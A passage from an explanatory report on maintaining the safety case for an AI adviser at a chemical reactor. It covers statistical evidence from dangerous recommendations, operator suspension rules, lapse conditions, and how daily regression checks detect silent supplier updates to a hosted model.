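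A dangerous recommendation is also evidence against the adviser when the operator rejects it. If only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, as claimed, the chance of at least one in a year is about 18%, so a single one does not refute the claim. The chance of two or more is only about 2%. Even one weakens what the company can claim from its own records. If one of 200 recommendations is dangerous, the lowest dangerous rate it can claim is 1 in 42, instead of 1 in 67 if none are. The trip would then have to fail on no more than about 1 demand in 15,000, instead of 1 in 9,500.

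The company should also receive reports from other plants with the same adviser. Twenty similar plants would together produce 3,000 recommendations in nine months, as many as one plant would produce in 15 years. The combined record is useful only if the plants run the same version under similar conditions and report their failures. A plant may report no near misses because it is safe or because its staff are afraid to report them.

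### Who may suspend use, and when the case lapses

Any operator should be able to switch off the adviser immediately, without giving a reason first. The software should automatically suspend recommendations if the running score reaches 25 or the adviser's version doesn't match the approved one. Only the person responsible for the safety case should be able to restore them, after recording the cause and the remedy. That person should not be the production manager, who loses output while the adviser is off.

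Operators can usually keep the reactor running without the AI adviser. If the doubt is about a trip or the cooling, they need to shut the feed, because that hazard exists with or without AI advice.

The safety case should lapse on its expiry date, after any change that nobody has assessed, or if reviewers haven't explained an alarm within a fixed period, such as 30 days. Use of the adviser should then end unless someone renews the case.

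Adelard advises considering the safety case's upkeep while developing the AI, because upkeep may be practical only for systems that rarely change. If revalidation takes four months and the supplier releases an update every three months, the company has to skip some versions or use ones it hasn't revalidated.

### When a supplier changes a hosted model

A *hosted* model runs on the supplier's computers, and the reactor's software sends it readings over a network. The supplier can replace the model without changing its name or connection, so the company may not know that its evidence no longer applies.

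FDA's discussion paper, which sets no requirements, addresses a similar problem in medicine. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts of a device that can change, including the model, prompts, information retrieval, guardrails and user interface. Many devices build on another company's general-purpose model, called a *foundation model*. Mondaq notes that limited information about these models makes it hard to trace an error to the device itself. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), makers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own.

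Mondaq also reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. This could work for frequent, minor errors that doctors can correct, but it would be unsuitable for the reactor, where the first clear evidence of a rare error could be an overheated vessel.

The company's contract should therefore specify a fixed version of the model, notice of any change, and continued access to the old version while the company tests the new one. The company also needs its own check, because a supplier can break a contract by mistake. Each day, the software could send the model 59 stored plant states, chosen at random, and compare the answers with those from the approved version. If an update has changed at least 5% of answers, the chance of finding a difference is at least 95%. The company should also test a fixed set of dangerous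 states each day, such as a cool vessel full of reagent. Before using these tests, engineers have to measure how much the model's answers vary without an update.

If the answers differ by more than usual, the software should suspend the recommendations and tell the operators why. The company then treats the model as a new one, even if the supplier describes the change as minor. It returns to the approved version if it can, and otherwise runs the reactor without recommendations until the new version has passed its tests. It also reviews every recommendation made since the last successful check. This is probably only one or two if the checks are daily, but otherwise it could be months of recommendations, all recorded under a version that may not have produced them.
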